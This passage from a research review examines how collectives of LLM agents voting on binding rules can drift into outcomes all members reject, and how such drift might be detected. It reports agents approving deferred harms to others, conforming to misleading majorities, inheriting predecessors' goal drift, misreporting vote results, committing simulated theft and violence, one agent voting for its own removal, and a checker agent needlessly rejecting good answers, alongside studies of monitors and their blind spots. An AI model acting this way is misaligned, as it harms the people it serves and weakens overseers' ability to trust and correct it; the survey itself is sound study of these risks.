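The first row compares 21 of 40 runs with 30 of 40. The difference is statistically significant on its own (p = 0.035), but not after correcting for the six comparisons Rehm made (p = 0.211). Lawmaking may help when fish are plentiful, but the evidence is weak.

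On average, groups with laws did no worse than groups without them in any of the three lakes. This is modest evidence against drift, because the groups with laws should have done worse if harmful laws had tended to accumulate. Groups of one model, Mistral Small 4, were an exception in the first lake, where they did worse with laws than without them.

### Voting down the laws that would have helped

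The agents made 2,171 proposals in these games and enacted 531 of them, about a quarter. Whether they enacted a proposal depended heavily on what it would do.

| Type of law | Share of proposals | Share that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Catch limits | 46.6% | 35.4% |
| Welfare payments | 29.5% | 23.4% |
| Removal, with the victim named in the preview | 16.9% | 1.6% |
| Removal that would happen only later | 4.5% | 7.1% |

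In the smallest lake, at least one agent has to leave unless the group has savings. The agents there proposed 118 laws that named agents to be removed. Of the 91 that would have removed at least two at once, only one passed. The agent that wrote it had included itself among the four to be removed, and three of those four voted for it. The run in which it passed was the only one of the 40 runs with laws that lasted to the end without starvation.

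These groups stayed stuck in a state that was bad for everyone, like the two partners who would not admit a third, rather than drifting into one. The lake shrinks whatever the agents decide, and most groups collapsed after rejecting changes that might have saved some of their members. On average, 0.45 of the five agents survived, so each had about a one in eleven chance of surviving. If they had drawn lots early for one agent to leave, and the other four had then fished within the limit, each would have had a four in five chance.

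Two changes raised the success rate in this lake from 2.5% to 27.5%. One let the models reason at length before acting, and they then proposed and passed more removals. The other gave the group a treasury of 100 units at the start. Ten of the 11 groups that then succeeded kept all five members, because they could pay for the shortfall instead of making one member bear it. Buchanan and Tullock's point about compensation applies here too, since a group that can cover a member's loss has less reason to fight over who takes it.

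Letting one agent enact laws without a vote raised the rate to only 15%, which was not a statistically significant increase. Under this arrangement, every removal law passed, but the group enacted fewer laws overall than under majority rule.

### The same harm, put off until later

To find out why removals set for the future passed more often, Rehm took a law from one of the games and put altered versions of it to voters. The law protected the fish stock but also removed an agent once a threshold was crossed. One version set the threshold so that the removal happened at once and the preview showed which agent would be removed, while another set it so that the removal happened in a later round and the preview showed no effects.

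| When the removal happens | Share of ballots in favour |
|---|---|
| At once, with the victim named | 8.3% |
| Later, with an added line naming the victim | 32.6% |
| Later, with nobody named | 54.7% |

These rates are for individual ballots, and a majority vote would widen the gap. If five voters each approved independently at these rates, the immediate removal would pass about 0.5% of the time and the deferred, unnamed one about 59% of the time.

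Rehm also tested versions in which the clause raised the chosen agent's catch limit instead of removing it. The removal won 51.9 percentage points less support than this harmless version when the effect was immediate, but only 8.3 points less when the effect was deferred.

In the deferred case, two thirds of the voters mentioned the removal when they gave their reasons, so most had noticed the clause. Among voters who saw the full program instead of a one-sentence summary, 80% mentioned it. Support was lower in this group, but 35.4% still approved the deferred removal, compared with 4.2% for the immediate one.

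Delaying a removal raised support for it more than leaving the victim unnamed did. In a follow-up, an immediate removal won 9.3% of ballots when it named the victim and 15% when it named nobody, while a deferred removal that named nobody won 55%. Naming the victim of a deferred removal cut voters' support for their own removal by 38.6 points, but for another agent's by only 5.5.

Members who expect to lose from a step normally vote against it. In a group of five under majority rule, at most two members can then expect to lose from any step that passes, so drift that leaves everyone worse off takes at least three steps. Delaying the losses can remove that protection. Suppose a law gives each of five agents one unit now and will later take ten units from whichever agent is poorest. Agents that count only the immediate gain will pass it unanimously. If they pass five such laws and each takes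 from a different agent, every agent gains five units and loses ten.

Rehm's replay tested one law at a time, so it does not show that agents would approve such a series. A deferred law, adopted before anyone knows whom it will hurt, can be fairer than one aimed at a known victim, and it may be the only kind of removal law that a starving group can agree on. When fish were scarcest, the deferred removal law won about as much support as the harmless version. When fish were plentiful and removing someone would save nobody, it won 22.6 points less, so the voters still gave some weight to whether the sacrifice was useful.

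A short note added to the question can greatly change how the models vote. In a further test, Rehm asked them to vote on a law that would permanently remove one named agent. When scarcity was most severe, voters accepted their own removal on 34% of ballots without a note, 91% with a note about duty to the community, and 2.5% with a note telling them to act in their own interest.

Such swings make drift harder to show in these groups than among people with settled views. Showing it requires comparing the end state with the start according to members' original preferences, and one sentence can reverse what the agents' preferences appear to be.

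### Rules that follow incentives

Niranjani, Kumar and Tan (2026), in *Internal vs. External*, had six copies of GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model, play three games: gathering resources on a grid, contributing to a shared pool, and trading. An overseer removed the poorest or least productive agent at regular intervals. The agents began with no rules. Every ten turns, each could propose up to two amendments, and those that won a majority bound everyone from then on.

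The pool game gives the clearest results. Each agent receives ten units a round and decides how many to put into the pool, which the game multiplies and divides equally. Contributions make the group richer when the multiplier is 1.5 but lose a quarter of their value when it is 0.75.

Niranjani and colleagues compared the voting groups with groups that had no rules and with groups under fixed rules that a search program had developed for the 1.5 multiplier. They scored each group on productivity, survival and harm, and the highest score achievable in practice was about 0.60.

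| Multiplier | No rules | Rules the agents voted for | Fixed rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.332 | 0.380 | 0.470 |
| 1.0 | 0.422 | 0.465 | 0.475 |
| 0.75 | 0.513 | 0.536 | 0.477 |

The groups that voted did better than those without rules at every multiplier. The agents could see which multiplier applied and wrote rules to suit it, whereas the fixed rules required full contributions even when these destroyed value.

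This is evidence against drift, at least in a simple game. The groups started without rules, so drift would have tended to push their scores below the "no rules" column. They also voted enough times for drift to occur, since six agents under majority rule can drift in three steps. But the score measures the group's performance, not how each agent would rank the result. It is also an average over ten runs, so a few could have gone badly.

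In the pool game, an agent could pay one unit to take three from another, and the fixed rules called for this against anyone who contributed less than the maximum. Groups that voted never proposed such a rule in any of their 30 runs across the three games. The ten pool-game runs matter most here, because only that game is described as offering this form of punishment. The agents did propose some penalties, such as 5% for contributions below a set level, but most of their rules described good behaviour without providing a way to enforce it.

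Niranjani and colleagues think self-governing groups are reluctant to impose sanctions on their own members. Rehm's agents proposed harm more readily, but they usually voted it down when they could see who would suffer. That reluctance would make a group less likely to drift through a series of votes that harm different members each time, because each vote needs a majority willing to impose a loss on someone else. It also makes it harder to stop members who take more than their share.

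### Fifteen days in a simulated town

In *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) ran a longer experiment with five simulated towns over 15 days. Each town had ten agents that had to earn energy to survive. Four towns each ran on a different model, and the fifth mixed all four. Agents at the town hall could propose laws, which passed with 70% approval among those present. Some decisions, including the removal of an agent, were irreversible.

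| Model | Agents alive at the end | New constitutional articles |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 32 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 12 |
| Mixed | 3 | 15 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 0 |

These figures come from one run per town, but Akkil and colleagues repeated each set-up several times and report that they got the same general outcome, though the exact numbers varied.

The Claude town was the most active in making laws. Its agents cast 332 votes on 58 proposals, 98% of them in favour. Akkil and colleagues regard approval above 85% as a sign that members may be passing proposals without much scrutiny. In the mixed town, approval was close to 55%.

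Drift can take fewer steps when attendance is low. With all ten agents present, a law needs seven votes, and reaching an outcome that all ten reject takes at least four steps. But the agents cast 332 votes on 58 proposals, an average of fewer than six per proposal. If six agents attend, five can pass a law. Two sets of five need not have a member in common, so two steps would be enough.

Nothing in the voting record suggests that a series of majority votes led the ten agents to an outcome they all rejected. Only about seven of the 332 votes were against, all ten agents survived, and none committed theft, violence or arson. If each law had hurt some of the voters, there would have been more votes against, unless those agents were absent or voted for their own losses. So few votes against could instead be consistent with a mistake that the agents shared, which even a unanimity rule cannot prevent.

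Seven agents in the mixed town had died by the end, so it looks more like a group that finished worse off. But agents could die by running out of energy as well as by a vote, so the number of deaths does not show that the laws caused them. None of the 11 indicators that Akkil and colleagues use measures whether agents would have preferred to go back to the beginning.

Agents did not always know the results of their votes. The mixed town approved a new member called Lux, and its records listed the decision as carried out, but Lux never appeared. The survivors spent several days preparing for its arrival and published a letter of welcome. In another case, an agent claimed that a proposal had passed when the town had rejected it 37 hours earlier. A group that is wrong about its current state cannot reliably compare that state with an earlier one.

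The agents also traded fewer votes than their conversations suggested. In the Grok town, agents made about 25 explicit offers to buy votes. Akkil and colleagues checked the records of votes and payments and could confirm only two trades across all five towns, and in one of these the recipient returned the money. Riker and Brams's paradox depends on members trading systematically, but these agents rarely completed a trade.

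According to *EMERGENCE WORLD*, Emergence AI's account of its own project, an agent called Mira cast the deciding vote for its own removal. In its diary, Mira described the vote as "the only remaining act of agency that preserves coherence". The theory's formula for the shortest drift rests on the basic assumption that members vote for steps they prefer to the status quo. If Mira's vote did not reflect such a preference, it broke that assumption, and a member who votes this way could approve every step and still rank the result last.

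### Votes without laws, and laws without votes

Few other simulations combine voting with binding rules. In *Law in Silico* (2025), for example, the agents can bring court cases but do not vote on laws. A separate language model reviews the cases at set intervals and decides whether to add, change or remove laws, so a bad series of laws would result from that model's decisions rather than from majority votes.

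Rehm describes several systems with the opposite limitation. In NomicLaw, agents propose rules and vote on them, but nobody carries them out. In another version of the fishery, agents elect a leader who guides their discussion, but each agent still decides for itself how much to fish.

### How discussion changes members' minds

A group can also drift because its members' views change between votes. Researchers have mostly studied these changes by asking agents for ratings or answers, not by having them take binding votes.

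In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025) gave six models moral dilemmas, such as whether to push one person to their death to save five. The models were GPT-4.1 and versions of Llama, Gemma, Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and QwQ. Each model rated how acceptable the harmful action was from 1 to 7, either alone or while discussing it for six rounds with one or two copies of itself.

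All six models rated direct harm as more acceptable in groups, although GPT-4.1 did so reliably only in groups of three. Across the six models combined, discussion multiplied the odds of a rating above any given point on the scale by about 1.8. Ratings did not change significantly in dilemmas where the harm was indirect, such as pulling a switch.

The agents gave ratings rather than votes, but a shift of this size could easily change the result of a vote. If 45% of agents would approve a harmful action before discussion, multiplying the odds of approval by 1.8 would raise support to about 60%, so a majority vote would pass the action instead of rejecting it.

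Human groups shift in the same direction, and earlier work suggests that their members give more weight to consequences. Keshmirian and colleagues find that the agents instead became less sensitive to moral rules or more impartial between strangers and people they knew, depending on the model. The dilemmas were about harm to others, so the results don't show whether discussion also makes agents more willing to accept losses themselves. Rehm's results suggest that agents protect themselves more strongly when they can see that they are the victim.

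### Following the majority

Agents may also change their answers simply because others disagree. In *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives*, Ko, Shin and colleagues (2026) had one agent answer factual and reasoning questions after reading the opinions of five others. They told some of the five to argue for a particular wrong answer.

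Most models handled one or two misleading opinions out of five, but their accuracy fell sharply when three opinions gave the same wrong answer. When all five gave that answer, Gemma3 12B was right less than 10% of the time. The main tests used older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku, although a model trained to reason at length was similarly vulnerable. One agent made each final decision without a vote.

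In a group that votes repeatedly, the same tendency could produce the political momentum described earlier. Suppose three of five agents support a proposal and the other two then adopt the majority's view. The next proposal of the same kind starts with five supporters, although no agent has offered a new argument.

However, when agents change their answers after hearing from others, the new answers are often better. In *Reaching Agreement Among Reasoning LLM Agents*, Ruan, Wang and colleagues (2025) let models exchange their reasoning on mathematics and general-knowledge questions and then answer again.

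| Questions | Model | Correct before | Correct after | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Llama 3.1-8B | 43% | 79% | 64 of 100 |
| General knowledge | DeepSeek-R1 | 62% | 63% | 1 of 100 |
| Competition mathematics | Llama 3.1-8B | 3% | 54% | 70 of 90 |
| Competition mathematics | DeepSeek-R1 | 70% | 72% | 10 of 90 |

The weaker model changed its answer far more often and benefited greatly. Many systems choose their final answer by majority vote, but Ruan and colleagues point out that the majority may not last. In their example, three agents answer 17, 17 and 13. After they compare their reasoning, one switches from 17 to 13, which gives the correct answer a majority. A vote one round earlier would have chosen 17.

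These two experiments differ mainly in that one included agents instructed to mislead, while in the other every agent was trying to be right. An agent that follows good reasoning will give better answers when the others are honest, but its willingness to change its answer also makes it more likely to adopt a wrong one when most of the others are wrong.

Groups of agents can fail without anyone misleading them. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) classifies records of failed group work and counts 2,677 in which the group reached or settled its decision in a flawed way. In 1,913 of these, the agents agreed too early, and in 1,053 they treated one another's agreement as evidence without checking the answer. These counts show which problems are common among failures, but not how often groups fail.

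Agents in a debate can also lose track of the question. Niranjani and colleagues cite work by Becker and others that calls this "problem drift" and treats it as a chronic failure of unstructured debate. It could contribute to a harmful series of votes, since agents that have forgotten the original aim would have trouble noticing that they are moving away from it. But problem drift differs from such a series because the debate itself doesn't pass any proposals, and the agents need not dislike where it ends.

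### A few members who never change their minds

In *When Extremists Enter LLM Societies*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) placed a few stubborn agents in groups of 104. In three of the four scenarios, these agents always gave the most extreme answer on a seven-point scale. After the group had talked, Chen and colleagues measured how far its average opinion had moved towards that extreme.

In a discussion of a congressional election with five extremists, groups based on GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3.6-Plus moved by about 2.8 to 2.9 points, while groups based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 moved by 0.9. In a discussion of a financial crisis, the shift was 2.80 points with one extremist and 2.83 with ten.

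Chen and colleagues compared these results with a survey taken before any discussion, rather than with a discussion among ordinary agents, so the results don't establish that one extremist can sway a hundred others. Talking about a financial crisis might have alarmed the group even without an extremist. Ten extremists had hardly more effect than one, which fits that explanation as well as it fits a single very persuasive agent.

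The fourth scenario has a better comparison. The agents played five rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players do well if both cooperate but each gains by betraying the other. Groups of GPT-5.5 agents cooperated in 95.4% of moves without extremists and 83.0% with extremists, which always betrayed their partners. Five of the 104 agents were extremists, and their own moves would lower the figure only to about 91%. The remaining drop of about eight points must come from ordinary agents cooperating less.

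Chen and colleagues did not hold binding votes. If extremists had the same influence on voters, they could tip a close decision without becoming a majority. They would not necessarily cause drift, because the extremists would like the result if the group moved to their favourite position.

The mix of models in a group can also change how its members act. In Akkil and colleagues' towns, Grok agents broke the rules against theft, violence and arson in 4.6% of their actions when they lived only with one another, and in 0.4% when they lived with other models. For Claude agents, the rate rose from zero to 0.04%. Admitting new members to a collective may therefore change how the old ones behave, as well as the number of votes on each side.

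### Continuing what earlier agents started

Agents often take over work from other agents and can read what their predecessors did. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) tested whether they also inherit their predecessors' mistakes. In the simulation, which involves no voting, a single agent invests money for a fund that wants the highest profit, while messages urge it to favour companies with low emissions.

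Nearly all the newer models that Menon and colleagues tested kept to the profit goal for 30 steps. The researchers then had an older model, GPT-4o-mini, run the fund for 30 steps. It strayed from the goal, and they gave its record to the newer models. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash usually kept straying from the goal. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to it.

In a related test, the agent had to reduce emissions first and pursue profit later. After taking over from GPT-4o-mini, several models recognised that the goal had changed and put new money into profitable companies, but failed to sell the low-emission shares the fund already held.

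If the members of a collective judge every new proposal well but treat existing laws as settled, a bad law stays in force until somebody proposes to repeal it. The danger may be greater when new agents join, because they know the starting state only from records written after the group had begun to change it.

It is uncertain how far this applies to other tasks. Menon and colleagues repeated the test with agents that ranked emergency-room patients, and concluded that the effect of inherited records depends heavily on the setting.

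### Agreement by chance

*When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?* (Tanaka, 2026) shows that when every agent ends up with the same view, they may have agreed by luck rather than for a good reason. Copies of GPT-4o repeatedly chose a name for the same object. In each exchange, one agent told another which name it would use, and the listener remembered it. No name was better than another, and the agents received no reward for agreeing.

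In groups of 24 with three possible names, the agents moved towards a common name, but the winning name varied between runs. Tanaka calls this *memetic drift*, after the random drift of genes in a population.

The process is easy to follow in Tanaka's mathematical model. Each agent has a probability of using each name. After hearing a name, the listener moves a fraction α of the way towards it:

new probability = (1 − α) × old probability + α × (1 if it heard that name, 0 if not).

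Suppose the names are Dog and Cat, every agent starts at 50%, and α is 0.2. If the first speaker happens to say Cat, the listener's probability of saying Cat rises to 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 = 60%, so it is more likely to say Cat than Dog when it speaks. The listener has treated a random choice as evidence, and enough random choices in the same direction lead the group to agree.

If the agents told one another their exact probabilities, everyone would stay at 50%. The group moves away from 50% because an undecided speaker still has to say one name or the other. In the model, the number of exchanges needed for agreement grows with the square of the group's size.

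Group size also affects which name wins. When eight GPT-4o agents chose between two names, the winner varied from run to run. With 800 agents, Cat always won. The agents had a slight preference for Cat, which chance could easily outweigh in a small group. In a large group, the random choices largely cancelled out, so the shared preference determined the winner.

The agents did not vote on the names, and none had a reason to reject the result. In the ViSE model, large groups avoid most harmful proposals because each member's gain or loss is independent of everyone else's. The experiment still casts doubt on whether large groups of agents would have the same protection, because copies of one model may share a slight misjudgement. Adding more copies would then make the mistake more certain to win. If the misjudgement makes a harmful proposal look attractive to all of them, they could approve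 it unanimously.

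## How drift can be detected

Groups usually review a proposal by asking whether it would improve on the present situation. During drift, most members can truthfully answer yes every time, so the group can review each step carefully and still find nothing wrong. To detect drift, someone has to compare the present state with an earlier one or keep a record that connects the steps.

### Why checking each step is not enough

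In the last vote of the four-option example, members 2 and 3 were right that *d* was better for them than *a*. Even a perfectly informed reviewer would find the loss only by comparing *d* with *c*, where the group began.

A single AI agent can cause a similar problem without any voting. *SafetyDrift* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026) describes an agent that reads a confidential file, writes a summary and emails it outside the company. Each action looks normal, but together they leak data. When a language model judged each action without seeing the earlier ones, it flagged 52.6% of the runs that ended in a violation and 38.2% of the safe runs. Also showing it the three most recent actions raised these figures to 57.9% and 47.1%.

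*How Fast Do Agents Rot* (2026) likewise finds that the intermediate steps of failing runs do not look unusual in isolation. It still recommends checking individual steps wherever this can be done reliably, because an early error tends to persist to the end. Such checks help when a step contains a mistake, such as a wrong sum, but drift can occur without any mistakes.

### Voting on the reference state

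The simplest test is to ask every member whether they prefer the present state or the reference state. If everyone chooses the reference state, the group has drifted. The test requires one extra ballot and an accurate description of both states.

A divided result can be a warning. After two of the three proposals in the opening example, two of the three members would already choose the starting point over the current position, and the third proposal leads to an outcome that all three reject.

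A group needs to begin testing only once it has taken the minimum number of steps that drift requires. Under the assumptions in the first section, 100 members who need 90 votes to pass anything cannot drift in fewer than ten steps. From the tenth step on, any change could complete the drift, so the group should test after each one.

The wording of the question also matters. "Would you rather we had never bought the cameras?" is a better test for drift than "Shall we take the cameras down?", because the answer to the second also depends on money the city can't recover. If the result automatically returns the group to its starting point, members may answer based on what they expect the group to do next.

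Comparing the present only with the start can miss a later loss. If every member gains five units and then loses four, they all still prefer the present to the start but would rather go back to the peak. To detect this, the group has to compare the present with every earlier state, which after 20 steps means 20 comparisons per member.

Language models do not always give the same answer to the same question, so a test that requires unanimity can miss drift. Suppose a group of five has drifted and each agent answers correctly 95% of the time. All five then choose the reference state only 77% of the time. Asking each agent three times and taking its most common answer raises this to 96%, if the errors are independent. With 100 agents and one question each, all of them would choose the reference state less than 1% of the time. If the group instead investigates whenever at least 90 choose the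 reference state, it detects the drift about 99% of the time.

Bridgeford and Helm, in *Detecting Perspective Shifts in Multi-agent Systems* (2025), also compare a group at two times. They ask the agents the same questions each time and test whether the answers have changed. Their method detects any change, for better or worse, so members would still need to say which state they prefer.

### Recording who approved each step

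A group that records individual votes can often rule out drift without holding an extra ballot. It starts with a list of all its members and, after each successful proposal, crosses off everyone who did not vote for it.

Here is how this might go for five agents, three of whom must support a proposal to pass it.

| Step | Votes in favour | Agents who have approved every step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C | A, B, C |
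| 2 | B, C, D | B, C |
| 3 | A, C, E | C |
| 4 | A, D, E | None |

After three steps, agent C has approved every step. If C votes honestly and has stable, transitive preferences, C must prefer the present state to the starting one, so the five agents cannot unanimously reject the present state in favor of the start. After the fourth step, no agent has approved every step, which triggers the alarm.

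This method follows from the minimum-length result in the first section, but researchers have not tested it. The alarm cannot sound until the number of steps reaches the Nakamura number, which is three for these five agents.

An alarm means only that drift has become possible. If a random three of the five agents supported each step, the list would be empty within five steps 64% of the time and within ten steps 97% of the time, even if every step were harmless. The alarm is therefore best used to decide when to hold a direct vote. If some agents then say they prefer the present to the start, the group can begin a new list with their names and continue as before.

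The method also works with a secret ballot. Each time a proposal passes, the group counts the members who did not vote for it and adds that number to a running total. While the total is smaller than the number of members, at least one member must have voted for every proposal that passed. With five members and votes of three to two, the total is 2, then 4, then 6, so the warning comes at the third step. This is one step earlier than in the table, because the vote counts don't show that C voted yes each time.

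The record takes almost no effort to keep, but it can miss drift. The colleagues who voted unanimously for one, two and then three office days would all still be on the list, even though they originally preferred the starting point to the result. Agents that overlook a delayed loss would stay on it too. Poor attendance can cause false alarms, because the group has to cross off absent members who may have welcomed the change. The group can avoid this by asking them afterwards how they would have voted.

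### Adding up gains and losses

Another method is to keep a running total of each member's gains and losses. After each vote, someone estimates what the change was worth to each member and adds that to the member's total. If all the totals are below zero, the group has drifted.

Members can spot possible drift earlier from the totals if they agree that a unit is worth the same to each of them. In the opening example, the first proposal leaves the group two units worse off overall. Without that agreement, the group can still watch for totals that keep falling.

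The group has to record losses when it commits to them. Each of the hypothetical laws in the previous section gives five agents one unit now and will later take ten units from one of them. If the record includes only payments already made, every agent stands at +5 after five laws. If it also includes an expected loss of two units per agent for each law, every agent's total is below zero after the first law.

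Estimating each step separately can still go wrong when steps interact. Each of the ten stream diversions looked like a gain of three units, and only comparing the whole lake before and after would reveal the loss of the fish. Small errors can also add up. If every estimate is 0.2 units too high, the total is 5 units too high after 25 steps, while random errors of that size would typically leave it only about 1 unit off.

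Language-model agents should keep the totals outside their conversation. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (Şenol, 2026) tested GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3 70B and Gemma 3 12B on 100-turn tasks such as tracking a budget or the stock in several warehouses. When the models had to rely on the full conversation, their accuracy fell from about 60% in the first five turns to about 10% after turn 20. When they were given an exact summary of the current state instead, it averaged between 65% and 71% over those later turns. Stronger models may stay accurate for longer. GPT-4o-mini's repeated replies became more similar in wording as its accuracy fell, so consistent replies don't prove that an agent still has the right balance.

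A program can also check an agent's arithmetic. Dubey (2026), in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, recalculated the total that each run reported from the data the agent had actually received. This caught 60% of failures, and 96% when the program also confirmed that the agent had made every required request. A statistical monitor caught 54% on the same runs and wrongly flagged 17% of the healthy ones. The recalculation flagged none of 63 healthy runs and none of another 64 in a later test, though its actual false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 2%.

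### The cumulative-sum test

A group may want an alarm that ignores small fluctuations but reacts when small changes keep going the same way. The statistician E. S. Page described such a test in 1954. It is called the cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM:

*S*ₜ = max(0, *S*ₜ₋₁ + *x*ₜ − *k*), with *S*₀ = 0

Here *x*ₜ is the harmful change measured at step *t*, such as the average loss per member. The allowance *k* is the amount of change the group treats as normal. The sum *S* grows when changes exceed the allowance and shrinks when they fall below it, but never drops below zero. The alarm sounds when *S* reaches a chosen limit.

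Suppose every step does 0.2 units of harm, the allowance is 0.1 and the limit is 1.

| Step | Harm at this step | Total harm | *S* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 9 | 0.2 | 1.8 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 0.2 | 2.0 | 1.0 (alarm) |

The test triggers at step ten. A rule that flags any single step above 0.5 never triggers, however long this continues.

CUSUM also detects a change of direction sooner than a running total does. If the first 20 steps each bring a gain of 0.2 units, the members gain 4 units in total. If each later step then loses 0.2 units, the running total takes more than 20 of those steps to fall below zero. CUSUM triggers after ten, because *S* is still zero when the losses begin. The members are still better off at that point than they were at the start, so the alarm is a warning and not proof of drift.

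Because of the allowance, harm of exactly 0.1 units per step never triggers the alarm in the example, even after 100 steps have added up to 10 units. An allowance of zero would catch this harm, but it would also respond to ordinary noise, including the chance-driven shifts that Tanaka observed. A group that uses CUSUM should therefore keep a plain running total as well.

A drift can end before the cumulative sum grows large enough to reveal it. Dubey compared a CUSUM monitor with one that has no memory, in 1,002 runs where a fault occurred partway through. The CUSUM monitor's detection rate was 9 percentage points higher when the run ended within three steps of the fault, and 40 points higher when the run continued for at least nine steps after it. For a drift of three large steps, a direct vote is the better test.

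In theory, the average delay before an alarm is at most the limit divided by the difference between the harm per step and the allowance, or ten steps in the example. Alqithami (2025), in *Adaptive Accountability in Networked MAS*, proves a similar bound for a version of CUSUM that adjusts its own limit. In his simulations of learning programs that share resources, the median delay was 71 steps according to the paper's summary but nine according to a later passage, so the practical speed is unclear. In groups of ten, detection alone left the rate of rule-breaking at 52%, and the rate fell to 41% only when the system also corrected the agents responsible.

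Noisy measurements make small changes hard to detect. Şenol simulated detectors for a fall in accuracy from 80%, with a 5% false-alarm rate. In a single 100-turn conversation, the detectors caught 80% of falls within 33 turns only if accuracy dropped by about 50 percentage points. Combining six conversations made a 20-point fall detectable, and combining 18 made a 10-point fall detectable. A collective could combine its members' measurements in the same way, though copies of one model may share errors that do not average out.

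### Which baseline to use

CUSUM needs a baseline against which to measure change. In Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt's *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), five simulated agents exchanged answers to 50 questions, and the correct answers to ten of them changed over time. A monitor with a fixed baseline kept raising alarms as the agents learned the new answers. A monitor that compared the agents only with their recent behaviour avoided most of those false alarms but missed gradual harmful change.

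The same thing would happen in the CUSUM example if the monitor subtracted the recent average from each new measurement. Once harm of 0.2 units per step became the average, each new step would count as zero. Like a vote on a single proposal, such a monitor would not compare the current state with the starting state.

Helm and colleagues conjecture that no monitor can both allow all honest learning and catch all gradual harm, but they have proved this only for particular kinds of monitor. A group can work around this by using a fixed baseline and having members judge each alarm, since they can say whether a change is an improvement.

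### Projects split to stay under a limit

Environmental law has dealt with a similar problem for decades. Many governments require an environmental assessment only for projects above a certain size, so a developer can avoid the assessment by splitting a large project into small parts.

In *Commission v Ireland* (1999), the Court of Justice of the European Union considered rules that required an assessment for peat extraction only on sites of at least 50 hectares. Developers could destroy a bog by extracting peat from many smaller sites without any assessment. The court ruled that countries that set size limits must also prevent developers from escaping the law by splitting projects. The EU's directive on environmental assessment, as amended in 2014, requires authorities to consider how a project's effects combine with those of existing and approved projects.

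US regulations from 1978 likewise said that agencies could not treat an action's effects as insignificant by breaking the action into small parts. In *Thomas v. Peterson* (1985), a federal appeals court relied partly on those regulations when it told the Forest Service to assess a logging road together with the timber sales the road would serve.

US protection has since weakened. In 2025, the Council on Environmental Quality, a White House body, withdrew its regulations. The same year, the Supreme Court ruled in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* that an agency assessing a railway did not have to consider the oil drilling and refining that the line might encourage. That case concerned separate projects, so courts may still object to splitting a single project into pieces.

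In a voting group, a rule like the one in *Thomas v. Peterson*, which considers steps that serve a common purpose together, would expose a planner who asks for a garden one piece at a time. It would not detect losses that fall on different members in turn from unrelated proposals. A rule that adds each proposal's effects to those of everything already approved would detect both, but it takes more work.

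### Searching for bad outcomes before the voting begins

The methods so far find drift during or after the voting. If a group knows its options and its members' rankings in advance, it can check whether drift is possible before the first vote. It draws an arrow from each option to every option that would defeat it, then follows the arrows from the status quo and marks each option it reaches. If every member ranks the same marked option below the status quo, drift is possible.

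In the four-option example, the arrows lead from *c* to *b*, from *b* to *a*, and from *a* to both *c* and *d*. The search therefore reaches *d* after three steps and gives a warning, because all three members prefer *c* to *d*.

This search requires comparing every pair of options. Four options make six pairs, but ten yes-or-no issues make 1,024 combinations and 523,776 pairs. No group could ask its members about all of these, so it would have to predict most of the answers, and a wrong prediction in a close vote could hide a real path or make a false one appear. The search also misses options that nobody has thought of yet.

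When there are many options, the search may give too many warnings. McKelvey's theorem implies that a group choosing a point on a plane can nearly always reach a bad outcome through some series of votes. Estimating how likely the group is to get there soon is therefore more useful than checking whether it can. Suppose the group in the four-option example starts at *c*, and each proposal is equally likely to be any of the three options not in force. The chance of reaching *d* is about 4% within three proposals and 46% within ten.

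Dhodapkar and Pishori made a similar calculation for single agents. They used 285 recorded runs to estimate how often an agent moves between levels of risk, then used those rates to calculate the chance of a violation within the next five steps. Starting from mild risk, the chance was 85% in research and communication tasks. In system administration, it was below 5% from every starting level.

Their monitor, which uses these probabilities, flagged 94.7% of the test runs that ended in a violation and 11.8% of the safe ones. The type of task may explain most of its large advantage over the judge that examined one action at a time. Across all 357 runs, flagging every communication and data-handling task would have caught 180 of 186 violations (97%) and wrongly flagged 20 of 171 safe runs (12%). The results therefore don't establish that following the agent's steps improves detection.

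### How reliable detectors are on AI agents

Other recent studies report high detection rates for agents that stray from their tasks. The monitor in *Beyond Suspicious Steps* (2026) checks whether an agent kept to its role, its goal and the evidence over a whole run. With GPT-4o or Qwen3.5-9B as the judge, it scored above 93% on every test and wrongly flagged at most 4.2% of harmless runs. The score combines the share of drifting runs it caught with the share of its alarms that were correct. A smaller judge model did worse on subtle cases.

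A monitor that catches nine in ten drifting runs and wrongly flags 4% of the others would still raise mostly false alarms if drift were rare. If one run in 100 drifts, 1,000 runs would produce nine correct alarms and about 40 false ones. A quick follow-up, such as a vote on the reference state, would help to tell the two apart.

Detectors may also fail when a group changes its model. Dubey set a monitor's thresholds on Qwen2.5 7B and applied them to Llama 3.1 8B on similar tasks. The monitor wrongly flagged 75% of the healthy runs and was barely better than chance at telling failed runs from healthy ones. After Dubey recalibrated it on Llama, it ranked a failed run above a healthy one 88.5% of the time. The main monitor caught 66% to 86% of goal drift cases in four of the five sets of runs that included them.

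An untrained supervisor can make a group perform worse. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (Shen, Gong and colleagues, 2026) describes a group in which one agent kept rejecting answers that were already good enough, because its role was to check them. Adding a language model to supervise a five-role group made its results worse at first. After training for the job, the supervisor improved them by 5.34 percentage points.

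Researchers have not agreed on a standard for detecting drift. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) concludes that current testing lacks a criterion for goal drift, although several groups have proposed one. Some figures that sound widely applicable are not measurements. For example, *Agent Drift* (2026) puts the median onset of detectable drift at 73 interactions, based on a simulation.

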